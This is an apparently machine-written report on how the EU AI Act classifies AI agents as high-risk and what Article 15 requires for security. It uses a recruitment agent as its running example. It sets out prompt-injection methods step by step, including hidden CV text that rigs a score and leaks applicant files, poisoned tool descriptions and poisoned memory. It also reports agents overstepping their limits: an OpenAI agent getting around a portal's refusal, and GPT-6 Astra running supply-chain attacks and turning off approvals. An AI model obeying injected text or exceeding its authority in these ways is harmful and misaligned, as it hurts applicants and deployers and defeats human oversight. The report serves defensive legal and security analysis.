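# Assessing the Security of Deployed AI Agents Against the Legal Requirements for High-Risk Systems

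## What is an AI agent, and when does the law treat one as high-risk?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans a series of steps and carries them out by calling other software, with little human involvement between steps. A chatbot replies with text, but an agent with access to a company's files, calendar and mail can also read the files, book a meeting and send the invitation. Firms and public bodies use agents in customer service, software development and accounting, and in work that directly affects people's lives, such as sorting job applicants, assessing credit, supporting clinical decisions and handling benefits claims.

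Such work can bring an agent under the strict rules for "high-risk" AI systems in the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024). Before selling a high-risk system, the supplier has to show that it meets a list of requirements, including resistance to attack. Resistance is hard to show for an agent, because it reads text written by strangers and then acts on that text with its owner's access rights. The supplier has to show it only if the law classifies the agent as high-risk, and that classification is fairly clear for a recruitment tool but not for an all-purpose office agent.

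### The parts of an agent

Suppose an employer advertises for a payroll accountant and 140 people apply. A recruiter asks the company's recruitment agent to rank the applicants and invite the best five to an interview.

The request goes to the model, the part of the agent that produces text. This is usually a large language model that the agent's developer rents from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. The model cannot open a file or send a message by itself. It receives a single block of text that begins with the developer's instructions, which describe the agent's job and its limits (score applicants against the job description, leave rejections to a recruiter). The instructions are followed by the recruiter's request and a list of tools, each with a short description. The recruitment agent's tools open CVs and cover letters, search the web, read and write the applicant database,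 and send email.

The model replies with a tool call, a request in a fixed format, in this case to open the CV of applicant 1. Ordinary software around the model, which developers often call the scaffold or harness, runs the request and adds the CV to the block of text, and the model produces its next output from the longer block. If the CV lists an obscure certificate, the model may then request a web search for the body that issued it. Next, it may call one tool to write a score and two lines of reasons to the database, and another to open the second CV. No programmer fixed the order of these steps in advance. After the last applicant, the model compares the scores and makes five calls to the email tool.

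Permissions limit what a tool call can achieve, whatever the model outputs. The email tool might be able to send to any address or only to addresses in the applicant database, and the database account might have the right to change every record in the company or only the records for this vacancy. Memory is text that the harness stores and feeds back later, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. During the payroll search, it holds notes on the first eighty applicants once their CVs no longer fit into the block. Between searches, it may hold a recruiter's remark that last year's hires from a certain firm left early, which can then affect the next ranking. Since instructions, request, CVs and memory all reach the model as a single text, an applicant can hide a command in a CV and hope that the model follows it, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

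*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which maps EU legislation for firms that build agents, lists five traits that set agents apart from other AI systems: planning, calling external tools, carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changing things outside the system, and adjusting the plan to the results. The recruitment agent has all five. Its developer decides how much it does without approval, and can require a recruiter to approve every email or let the agent send them all on its own.

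### The AI Act as product law

The AI Act does not define "agent". Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect its physical or virtual surroundings. Nannini and colleagues find that agents satisfy every clause of this definition. The wording on autonomy covers agents that need a click for each action through to those that need none, the wording on adaptation covers memory, and the wording on surroundings covers tool calls. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its AI Act help desk, the European Commission agrees that the existing definitions cover agents and says that agents are not a separate category.

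The Act regulates high-risk systems in the same way that EU law regulates machinery or toys. Articles 8 to 15 set out essential requirements in general terms, covering risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Technical standards then detail how a provider can meet them. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A system that conforms to it has a presumption of conformity under Article 40, which means authorities assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider who uses another method has to argue from the general wording of the Act that the method is good enough. Either way, the provider carries out a conformity assessment before the system reaches the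 market, signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

Most of the detailed standards are still missing. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the responsible European standards bodies, to produce the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, with the rest still in development. Article 17 covers quality management, which concerns how the provider runs its organisation. For the requirements on the system itself, including cybersecurity, providers so far have at most drafts to consult, and drafts carry no presumption of conformity.

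### Model and system, provider and deployer

Three organisations may be involved in the payroll ranking: the company that trained the model, the software firm that built the recruitment agent around it, and the employer. The Act gives each different duties.

The EU AI Act regulates the model and the system separately. A large language model counts as a general-purpose AI model, one able to do many different tasks. Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) requires its provider to supply technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", it also requires safety testing and incident reporting. The agent is an AI system, and if it is high-risk, it must meet the essential requirements in Chapter III. The model's compliance with Chapter V does not make the agent compliant with Chapter III. Nannini and colleagues explain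 that the firm building the agent has to obtain the model's documentation and account for the model's known weaknesses in its own risk management.

The reason for the split is practical. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of how the Act applies to agents, points out that a model company cannot foresee every risk that appears only after someone connects its model to particular tools in a particular setting. For example, OpenAI or Mistral cannot know whether the payroll agent's email tool can write to any address.

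The firm that built the agent is its provider, meaning the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The employer is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A deployer's duties are much lighter and concern how the system is used. For instance, it must assign competent people to oversee the system and must tell applicants about it. One organisation can hold both roles. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a legal blog's commentary on the Commission's guidance, warns that an employer whose own IT department builds an agent to sift CVs becomes a provider. The employer then has the same duties as a software company selling the same agent.

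### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that is covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I and must pass a third-party conformity assessment under that law. Annex I covers medical devices, machinery, toys, lifts and similar goods. An agent that suggests diagnoses from patient records can qualify this way if its purpose meets the legal definition of a medical device. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission reads "safety component" to include components whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that only tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency can therefore qualify, because a fault could cause fire or carbon monoxide poisoning.

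Under the other route, Article 6(2), a system is high-risk because of the use its provider intends for it. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It lists specific uses within each area, and the list is closed unless the Commission amends it by a formal legal act. The listed uses include scoring individuals' credit (point 5(b)), deciding eligibility for public benefits (point 5(a)), and recruiting or selecting people (point 4(a)), in particular placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates.

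The most detailed interpretation of these provisions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check systems on the market, will probably start from them. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's web page, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version had come to light by mid-October.

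The high-risk duties are not yet binding under either route. The original Act applied them from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the standards were late. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market before the relevant cut-off date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission's draft still gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026. Transparency duties under Article 50, which cover agents that talk to people or generate content, did start on 2 August 2026.

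### Why the recruitment agent is high-risk and an email assistant is not

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list from high-risk status if the system does only one of four kinds of work: performing a narrow procedural task, improving something a human has already finished, detecting patterns in past human decisions without replacing or influencing them absent proper human review, or doing a preparatory task for a later assessment. All four are meant to cover systems that have no material influence on the decision. The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies, documents its reasons and registers the system. A market surveillance authority can ask for the documents, overrule the judgment and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to get round the rules.

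The exemption does not cover systems on the list that profile people, which are always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height need not count as profiling unless the system also makes a judgment or prediction about them.

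The Commission's draft works through many recruitment tools one at a time, and several of them match things that the recruitment agent does.

| Function, as a stand-alone tool | Result in the draft guidelines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring or ranking applicants | High-risk | The ranking is a main input to the decision |
| Searching online sources for a background check and producing a risk score | High-risk | Material influence, and profiling |
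| Organising CV contents in a searchable database | Exempt | Limited function, no material effect on selection |
| Checking a professional licence against an official register | Exempt | Narrow procedural task with a yes-or-no result |
| Proposing interview slots | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Acknowledging receipt of applications by email | Exempt | No influence on who is chosen |

The agent that fills the payroll vacancy is high-risk because it ranks applicants. None of the four exemptions fits a ranking that determines who gets an interview. Even if one did, the agent would lose the exemption because scoring people on how well they are likely to do the job meets the definition of profiling.

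Having a recruiter read the list before anyone is invited does not change the classification. In the same draft, the European Commission holds that human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, and that a provider cannot lower the classification simply by requiring a human check. One of its examples of a high-risk system is a matching tool whose users keep full discretion to override the ranking.

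A provider might try to keep the exemption for an agent's harmless functions by selling it as a bundle of modules, with ranking in one and scheduling and correspondence in others. The draft rules this out where the parts together serve a high-risk purpose, and it mentions agentic systems explicitly. Only functions that are genuinely separable, and whose output does not feed into the decision, can keep their exemption. It is unclear how far this rule extends for agents. Paragraph 75 applies it only where the parts share a high-risk purpose, but paragraph 90, read alone, denies the exemption to any system that forms part of an agentic system, and it cites paragraph 72, which deals with something else. The condition in paragraph 75 is probably the intended rule, and the final version may settle the question.

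An assistant that looks after a manager's inbox reads incoming mail, drafts replies, books meetings, updates a task list and sends messages. It may use the same model and harness as the recruitment agent and almost the same tools, and it too reads text from strangers. Nannini and colleagues, who sort agents into nine categories by what they do, list its main obligations as the transparency rules of Article 50 and data protection law. They list no essential requirements for it, because Annex III does not include inbox management. The two agents give an attacker much the same openings, but Chapter III requires only the recruitment agent's provider to prove anything about them.

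A user can move the assistant across this line without changing its code. If the manager tells it to put the most promising job applications at the top of the inbox, it is prioritising applications, which the draft counts as evaluating candidates. The AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide for developers, gives a similar example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. It advises teams to revisit the classification whenever an agent's purpose, data access or tools change, which they can do only if someone on the team notices the change.

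### A general-purpose agent in the hiring department

Many agents are sold without a specific purpose. Suppose a vendor sells one "for everyday office work" and doesn't mention hiring. The employer connects it to the applicant database and has it rank the 140 payroll applicants. It does the same work as the recruitment agent, but it is not obvious that the system is high-risk, or who would be responsible if it were.

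Classification under Annex III depends on the intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Read literally, this definition excludes hiring if the vendor never mentions it. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, however, if a vendor presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose is deemed to include those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A vendor that markets its agent this way and never mentions hiring would therefore be the provider of a high-risk system from the first sale, even if no customer ever uses it for hiring. A line in the terms of service forbidding hiring decisions is no defence if the product page shows the agent sorting CVs.

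A vendor could contest this using the draft itself. Two paragraphs earlier, the Commission says that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Paragraph 12 then relies on foreseeability to bring uses within the intended purpose. The two passages can be reconciled, since a use that the vendor leaves open is arguably not a misuse, but a court would have to accept that argument.

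If the vendor excludes hiring clearly and in all its materials, its agent stays outside the high-risk class, and the burden can pass to the customer. Under Article 25(1), a deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report treats using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose as such a change. An employer that used the agent for hiring would then be responsible for the risk management, technical documentation, conformity assessment and evidence of security for software that it did not write and probably cannot inspect.

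It is debatable whether typing a request changes a system's intended purpose. If the provider's documents define that purpose, an employer who ignores them has misused the product without changing its purpose. But the clause would lose much of its force if a customer could run a hiring process on an all-purpose agent and still count as only a user. The Commission's classification draft does not address this question, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

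The 2026 amendment tries to help the new provider by requiring the original one to cooperate. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe the revised Article 25(2), the original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system should not be adapted into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps an all-purpose agent out of the high-risk class under paragraph 12 is therefore also likely to release its vendor from the duty to cooperate. An employer who disregards the exclusion would then have a provider's full obligations but no claim on the vendor for the information needed to meet them. The duty mainly covers products such as the document summariser, which have a narrow, harmless purpose and whose makers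 never thought to forbid other uses.

Commentators disagree about how much of this amounts to a gap. Nannini and colleagues consider the lack of a category for agents a deliberate and sensible choice, because a law that regulates systems by what they do doesn't need rewriting when the architecture changes. They think an agent's provider should focus on what deployers will foreseeably do with it. They advise makers of general-purpose platforms either to block uses in employment, credit and health care through contracts and technical measures, or to build for the strictest rules that might apply. They wrote in April 2026, before the Commission's draft, which largely supports their view on this point.

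Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but worry that the core obligations apply only to the high-risk class. Agents with a large effect on the world can remain outside that class because nobody can say in advance what an adaptable system is for. They welcome the draft guidelines as much-needed clarity. However, the guidelines mainly clarify the position of a vendor who says nothing about high-risk uses, and do little about one who carefully excludes those uses and then has thousands of customers. The Act then relies on customers to recognise when they have become providers, and on national authorities to find those that do not.

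Some harms fall outside all eight areas. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, describe an autonomous agent that wrote and published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. No use in Annex III resembles this, and a better definition of intended purpose would not bring it under the Annex. The Service Desk's answer does, however, mention the Act's prohibitions on harmful manipulation, which apply to every AI system and may require safeguards in an agent's design. It also describes the European Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and notes that the EU's AI Office has issued a call for tenders that includes work on evaluating the safety and security of AI agents.

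## How are tool-using agents attacked?

An applicant can try to manipulate the recruitment agent without breaking into the employer's network, because the harness gives the model the text of each submitted document together with the developer's instructions. Most attacks on agents use this route or a similar one. The hostile text may come in through a CV, a tool description, the agent's stored notes, or a message from another agent. Agents have also exceeded their authority without being attacked.

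### Why a model cannot separate instructions from data

*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) uses the history of telephone networks to explain a family of computer flaws in which a machine treats data as commands. The networks once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could make free calls. Phone companies stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. SQL injection is a flaw of the same kind. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and some websites paste whatever a visitor types into a form straight into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then read or alter the database.

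In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent of the standard fix for SQL injection. That fix, the parameterised query, sends the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as commands and others as material to work on. Developers can wrap a CV in markers or train the model to give priority to their own text. David C accepts that such measures make an attack harder, but they do not create a boundary between commands and other text. Filters that block known phrases are less effective, because an attacker can always rephrase.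 He thinks it "very possible" that a complete fix will never come. He could be wrong, but a provider who has to prove security in the next few years cannot count on a complete fix.

A successful injection makes a plain chatbot give a bad answer, but an agent with tools can do more harm. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to take the worst outcome as the possible damage. In the case of the recruitment agent, a stranger could read the CVs of all 140 applicants, change their scores and send email in the company's name.

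### One CV, step by step

An applicant for a payroll job uploads a CV as a PDF. A person reading it sees two years as an accounts assistant and a diploma, but the file also contains several lines of white text on a white background. The tool that opens CVs extracts the text without its colour, so the model receives the hidden lines in the same form as the rest of the CV.

The hidden lines imitate a note in which the HR department says this applicant has already passed a first review and should receive a top score. If the model follows them, it next makes a tool call that writes 96 out of 100 to the database, with two lines justifying the score by the applicant's experience in reconciling accounts. The recruiter sees a high score with a plausible explanation. Applicant 87 moves into the top five, and the person who would have been fifth gets no invitation. The agent's permissions don't prevent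 this, because its job is to write scores.

The attacker can also use the same CV to steal data. More hidden lines tell the agent to email its notes on the other applicants to an address for an invented verification step. The model calls the database tool, then the email tool, and sends a file on 139 people out of the company in an ordinary message. Restricting the email tool to addresses in the applicant database would not prevent this, because the attacker applied for the job and his address is in the database. Removing the email tool would not be enough if the agent can open web pages, because the agent can include the data in the web address it requests, and the attacker's server records every request.

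These attacks work only if the model follows the planted text, and testing is needed to find out how often it does. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe a similar sequence in Google's coding platform Antigravity. Hidden instructions in a web page led an agent browsing for its user to collect the user's login credentials and send them to an outside server.

### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection first in its older list for language-model applications. It published a separate list for agents on 9 December 2025. The project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that agents need their own list because chatbots so quickly turned into systems that plan and act. OWASP (2025) plans to maintain both lists. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed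 to the new one, according to Open Source For You's *OWASP GenAI Launches Open Source Top 10 To Secure Agentic AI Systems*, and the expert reviewers included people from the European Commission and the US standards institute NIST.

OWASP's list has no legal force, and the AI Act has its own, shorter list of attacks. Nannini and colleagues add that OWASP's list appeared too late for the drafters of the European cybersecurity standard to use it in their working documents. It is still the closest thing to a common vocabulary. The table below gives its ten categories, each with an example from the recruitment agent.

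| Category | Example in the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text in a CV turns the task from ranking applicants into promoting one of them |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent emails applicant notes to an outsider |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An applicant reaches other people's records through the agent's database account |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A certificate-checking tool from an outside supplier carries hostile instructions |
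| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs a program hidden in a work sample |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | A false note about hiring policy stays in memory for the next search |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A forged message, supposedly from the payroll agent, asks for an applicant's bank details |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A wrong score passes into interview bookings and rejection letters |
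| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | The recruiter approves a manipulated ranking because the reasons read well |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent gets round a blocked website to finish a background check |

One attack can fall under several headings. Applicant 87's CV is a goal hijack when it changes the score and tool misuse when it triggers the email. The list does not show how often each risk occurs, but Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's guide, traces the categories to incidents in 2025, some of which appear below.

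### Poisoned tools and tool servers

Few developers write every tool their agent uses. Many connect it to tool servers, which are programs run by other companies that offer tools in a standard format, often the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, another vendor's summary, notes that agents can add tools, plugins and even other agents while running, so the set in use may differ from the one the provider examined before the sale.

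Each tool server supplies a short description of every tool, which the harness copies into the model's input so that the model can choose the right tool. But outsiders write these descriptions, and the model is no better able to recognise a hostile sentence in them than in a CV. Suppose the recruitment agent uses an outside service to check accounting certificates, and the service's operator adds a sentence to the description asking for the applicant's complete file with each request. The agent would then send the operator 140 files in the course of normal work. A recruiter would probably never see the sentence, since the screen may show only the tool's name, and the operator can add it months after the employer approved the service.

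In April 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through the description of a tool that only added two numbers. The description led the coding assistant Cursor to read the user's private access keys and send them in a spare field of its request to the tool. The demonstration had no victim.

An attacker can also tamper with the agent's software. In July 2025 someone placed a destructive prompt in an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installations by Cycode's count. Amazon withdrew the release and reported no damage to customers. A recruitment firm that builds on a harness it did not write faces the same risk, because a poisoned update reaches every employer it serves at once.

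### Poisoned memory

Hidden text in a CV normally stops having any effect once the payroll search is over, unless the harness saves it. The agent keeps notes on applicants whose CVs it has read. If one of those notes contains a made-up rule, for example that the employer prefers graduates of a certain training company, the harness will feed the rule back to the model in later searches. Somebody investigating an odd ranking in the autumn would have to trace it to a document from the spring, which the employer may have deleted.

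A false memory can affect everyone who shares that memory. Aikido lists reuse across sessions, roles and tenants (customers sharing the same software) among the properties that make agents different. If a recruitment agent learns from all of its provider's customers together, an applicant to one employer can influence hiring at another.

In February 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a document could plant false memories in Google's assistant Gemini. When he asked Gemini to summarise the document, it stored false facts about him in its long-term memory, and later conversations drew on them. The instructions delayed the storing until he typed an ordinary reply such as "yes", which made the action look like something he had requested. Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory, so an attentive user could have caught the attack, but a recruiter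 whose agent takes notes on 140 CVs is less likely to notice.

### The confused deputy

Applicant 87 had no access to the applicant database, but the agent did and used it for him. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to use rights that he lacks on his behalf. In conventional software, a developer can fix this by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they cannot reliably identify the source of a given passage of their input. He therefore advises developers to restrict what the agent can do rather than rely on keeping hostile text away from it.

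Access controls do not detect this attack because the database receives a valid request from an authorized account. The log shows the agent reading applicant records, which it does routinely.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail and files, had a flaw known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) until Microsoft fixed it in 2025. An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with other material, follow the instructions and send company data to the outsider. Cycode treats EchoLeak as proof that data theft through an assistant needs no click from the victim. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers.

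A similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, called GeminiJack, came to light in December 2025. Diana Kelley of Noma Security, the firm that found it, cites it in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can't Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025). She explains that whether a model treats a document's content as an instruction depends partly on how the application assembles the text. Her firm sells protection for AI systems, but David C, who doesn't, agrees with her on this point. Both products are more like the inbox assistant than the recruitment agent, but the weakness is the same.

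### From one agent to another

Nannini and colleagues list the systems a recruitment agent typically connects to: applicant-tracking software such as Workday or Greenhouse, a calendar, email and the internal HR database. Other agents may also read from and write to these systems. If the recruitment agent copies a hidden instruction from a CV into its summary of the applicant, an onboarding agent that later opens the summary receives the instruction from an internal record. The onboarding agent's developer may have applied looser checks to internal records than to outside documents, which would make the agent more likely to follow the instruction.

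The closest documented case to an instruction spreading between agents comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran agents based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on two hacking exercises, with access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took 19 malicious actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. CyberScoop reports that hostile instructions were planted where, according to the agent's own reasoning, other AI systems might read and execute them. In some runs, agents working on the same task left notes for one another on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The attempts failed, according to the AISI paper as quoted by software developer Simon Willison, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. The case shows agents trying to influence other systems through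 planted text, but it does not show an instruction spreading from one agent to another.

### Agents that exceed their authority without an attacker

Nobody had hacked AISI's agents or given them hidden instructions. OWASP's tenth category, Rogue Agents, covers systems that act outside their designated scope, and an agent can do this on a much more routine task than a hacking exercise.

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by the agency Services Australia.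 The portal also denied it some of the data it requested, as TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* recounts, and the agent found a way around the refusal. OpenAI's email to Services Australia describes a flaw that let anyone send the server instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

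The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records, and BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* cites a minister as saying that the portal held only aggregated statistics. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that its models had taken actions it did not intend. Accounts differ on whether the agent was in training or under evaluation, but either way it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the case is weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would do the same. The slow discovery is more troubling. OpenAI noticed the intrusion in August, during a retrospective review of billions of runs, and notified Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the event by TechRadar's count. An employer with one recruitment agent will rarely be able to carry out such a review.

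Poor instructions may explain such behaviour. OpenAI notes that the task prompt in AISI's July exercise named the networks the agents could attack and several that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI considers this a possible cause. Willison finds the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had left the internet open and switched off the classifiers, the filters developers use to block hacking requests.

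AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for this behaviour in a simulation. The model received a summary of earlier failed attempts at an exercise, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. In some runs, it attacked outside software that was not part of the exercise. It wrote malicious code, invented several developers, built trust with harmless contributions, and used some of these false identities to argue for accepting the code. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

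Better instructions only partly helped. AISI rewrote them to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out the whole attack. Astra also often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as permission, even in runs where it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An employer who requires approval for each of the recruitment agent's emails but automates the approvals could face the same problem.

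AISI says the main limit of its result is that the model may have recognised the simulation and changed its behaviour in response. The classifiers that OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity were also off.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* is more favourable to the same model, rating it better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope in a simulation of ordinary coding work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a report by the security firm Socket, gives the figures as 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks for Astra, or about one in 1,600, against 73 for Sol. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because AISI tested the models on a hard target after failed attempts, while most coding tasks give an agent little reason to look for workarounds. Socket accepts that Astra behaved better in OpenAI's tests but does not think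 they show that it will respect its limits everywhere.

The flagged cases are closer to office work than AISI's simulated attacks are. In one, Astra found a service credential and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. In another, it created users directly in a database, which bypassed the application's access controls. It also scheduled an automation after enabling every available action and turning off approval for each. A recruitment agent that did this could send the five invitations before the recruiter had seen the ranking.

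## What does the AI Act require a provider to show about security?

The AI Act deals with attacks on high-risk systems in one paragraph, Article 15(5), which legislators drafted before today's agents existed. The recruitment agent's provider has to make the agent resilient to attack, manage the remaining risk under Article 9, and show that it has done both in the technical documentation that Article 11 and Annex IV require. None of these provisions mentions agents or prompt injection, and none gives a figure for how much resistance is enough.

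### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15*, a page of its AI Act help desk, sets out the article's five paragraphs. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new text, shows that the 2026 amendment did not change their wording.

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". That last phrase could cover cybersecurity, which the paragraph does not name. Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13(3) requires the instructions to also give the level of robustness and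 cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the customer can expect. An employer buying the recruitment agent should therefore learn from the instructions how well it resists attack.

Paragraph 4 concerns robustness. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. If a system continues to learn after the sale, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later decisions. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 15 with testing methods, including stress tests and chaos engineering, which involves deliberately causing faults in a realistic environment. For example, engineers might cut off the applicant database halfway through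 the payroll ranking to see whether the agent stops or invents the missing scores.

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions for cybersecurity must suit the circumstances and the risks.

Some papers cite Article 15(4) for cybersecurity, as Nannini and colleagues do when describing the draft cybersecurity standard. Paragraphs 4 and 5 do overlap: Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that both demand resilience against disruptions to performance. But only paragraph 5 depends on an outside attacker, which matters for agents that misbehave on their own. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 into individual requirements, eight of them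 in Article 15. It traces feedback loops to paragraph 4, and model poisoning and confidentiality attacks to paragraph 5.

### The named attacks and the five verbs

Paragraph 5 lists weaknesses specific to AI that the provider's technical solutions must address "where appropriate". Data poisoning manipulates the training data. For example, if the provider trains a scoring component on past hiring decisions, someone with access to those records could add false ones that favour a certain college. Model poisoning manipulates pre-trained components, such as a model with a hidden defect that a firm downloads and builds on. Adversarial examples, also called model evasion, are inputs designed to make the model err. Confidentiality attacks extract secret information, such as personal data from the training set. The Act does not explain the last item, "model flaws", which could cover almost any weakness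 in the model.

The recruitment agent's provider will often be unable to control poisoning. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a recruitment system that uses a third party's model without further training. Such a provider has no training data of its own to protect. Any poisoning of the model would have happened at the model company, and the provider knows only what that company discloses. Punzi and colleagues warn that these information gaps can keep a provider from collecting the evidence it needs.

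The Act requires measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. For applicant 87's CV, the provider could try to prevent the attack by having the agent read only text that a person would see on the page. It could detect a successful attack by flagging scores that the applicant's experience does not support. It could respond by pausing the ranking and alerting the recruiter, and resolve the problem by deleting the false score and fixing the weakness. The meaning of "control for" is less clear, but a sensible reading is that the provider limits what a successful attack can do, for instance by preventing the email tool from sending notes on other applicants.

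A provider that relies on an input filter has addressed only prevention, the first of the measures listed in Article 15(5), and filters sometimes fail. Telling recruiters in the manual to watch for odd scores would not help much, because paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, while paragraph 4 calls for both technical and organisational measures.

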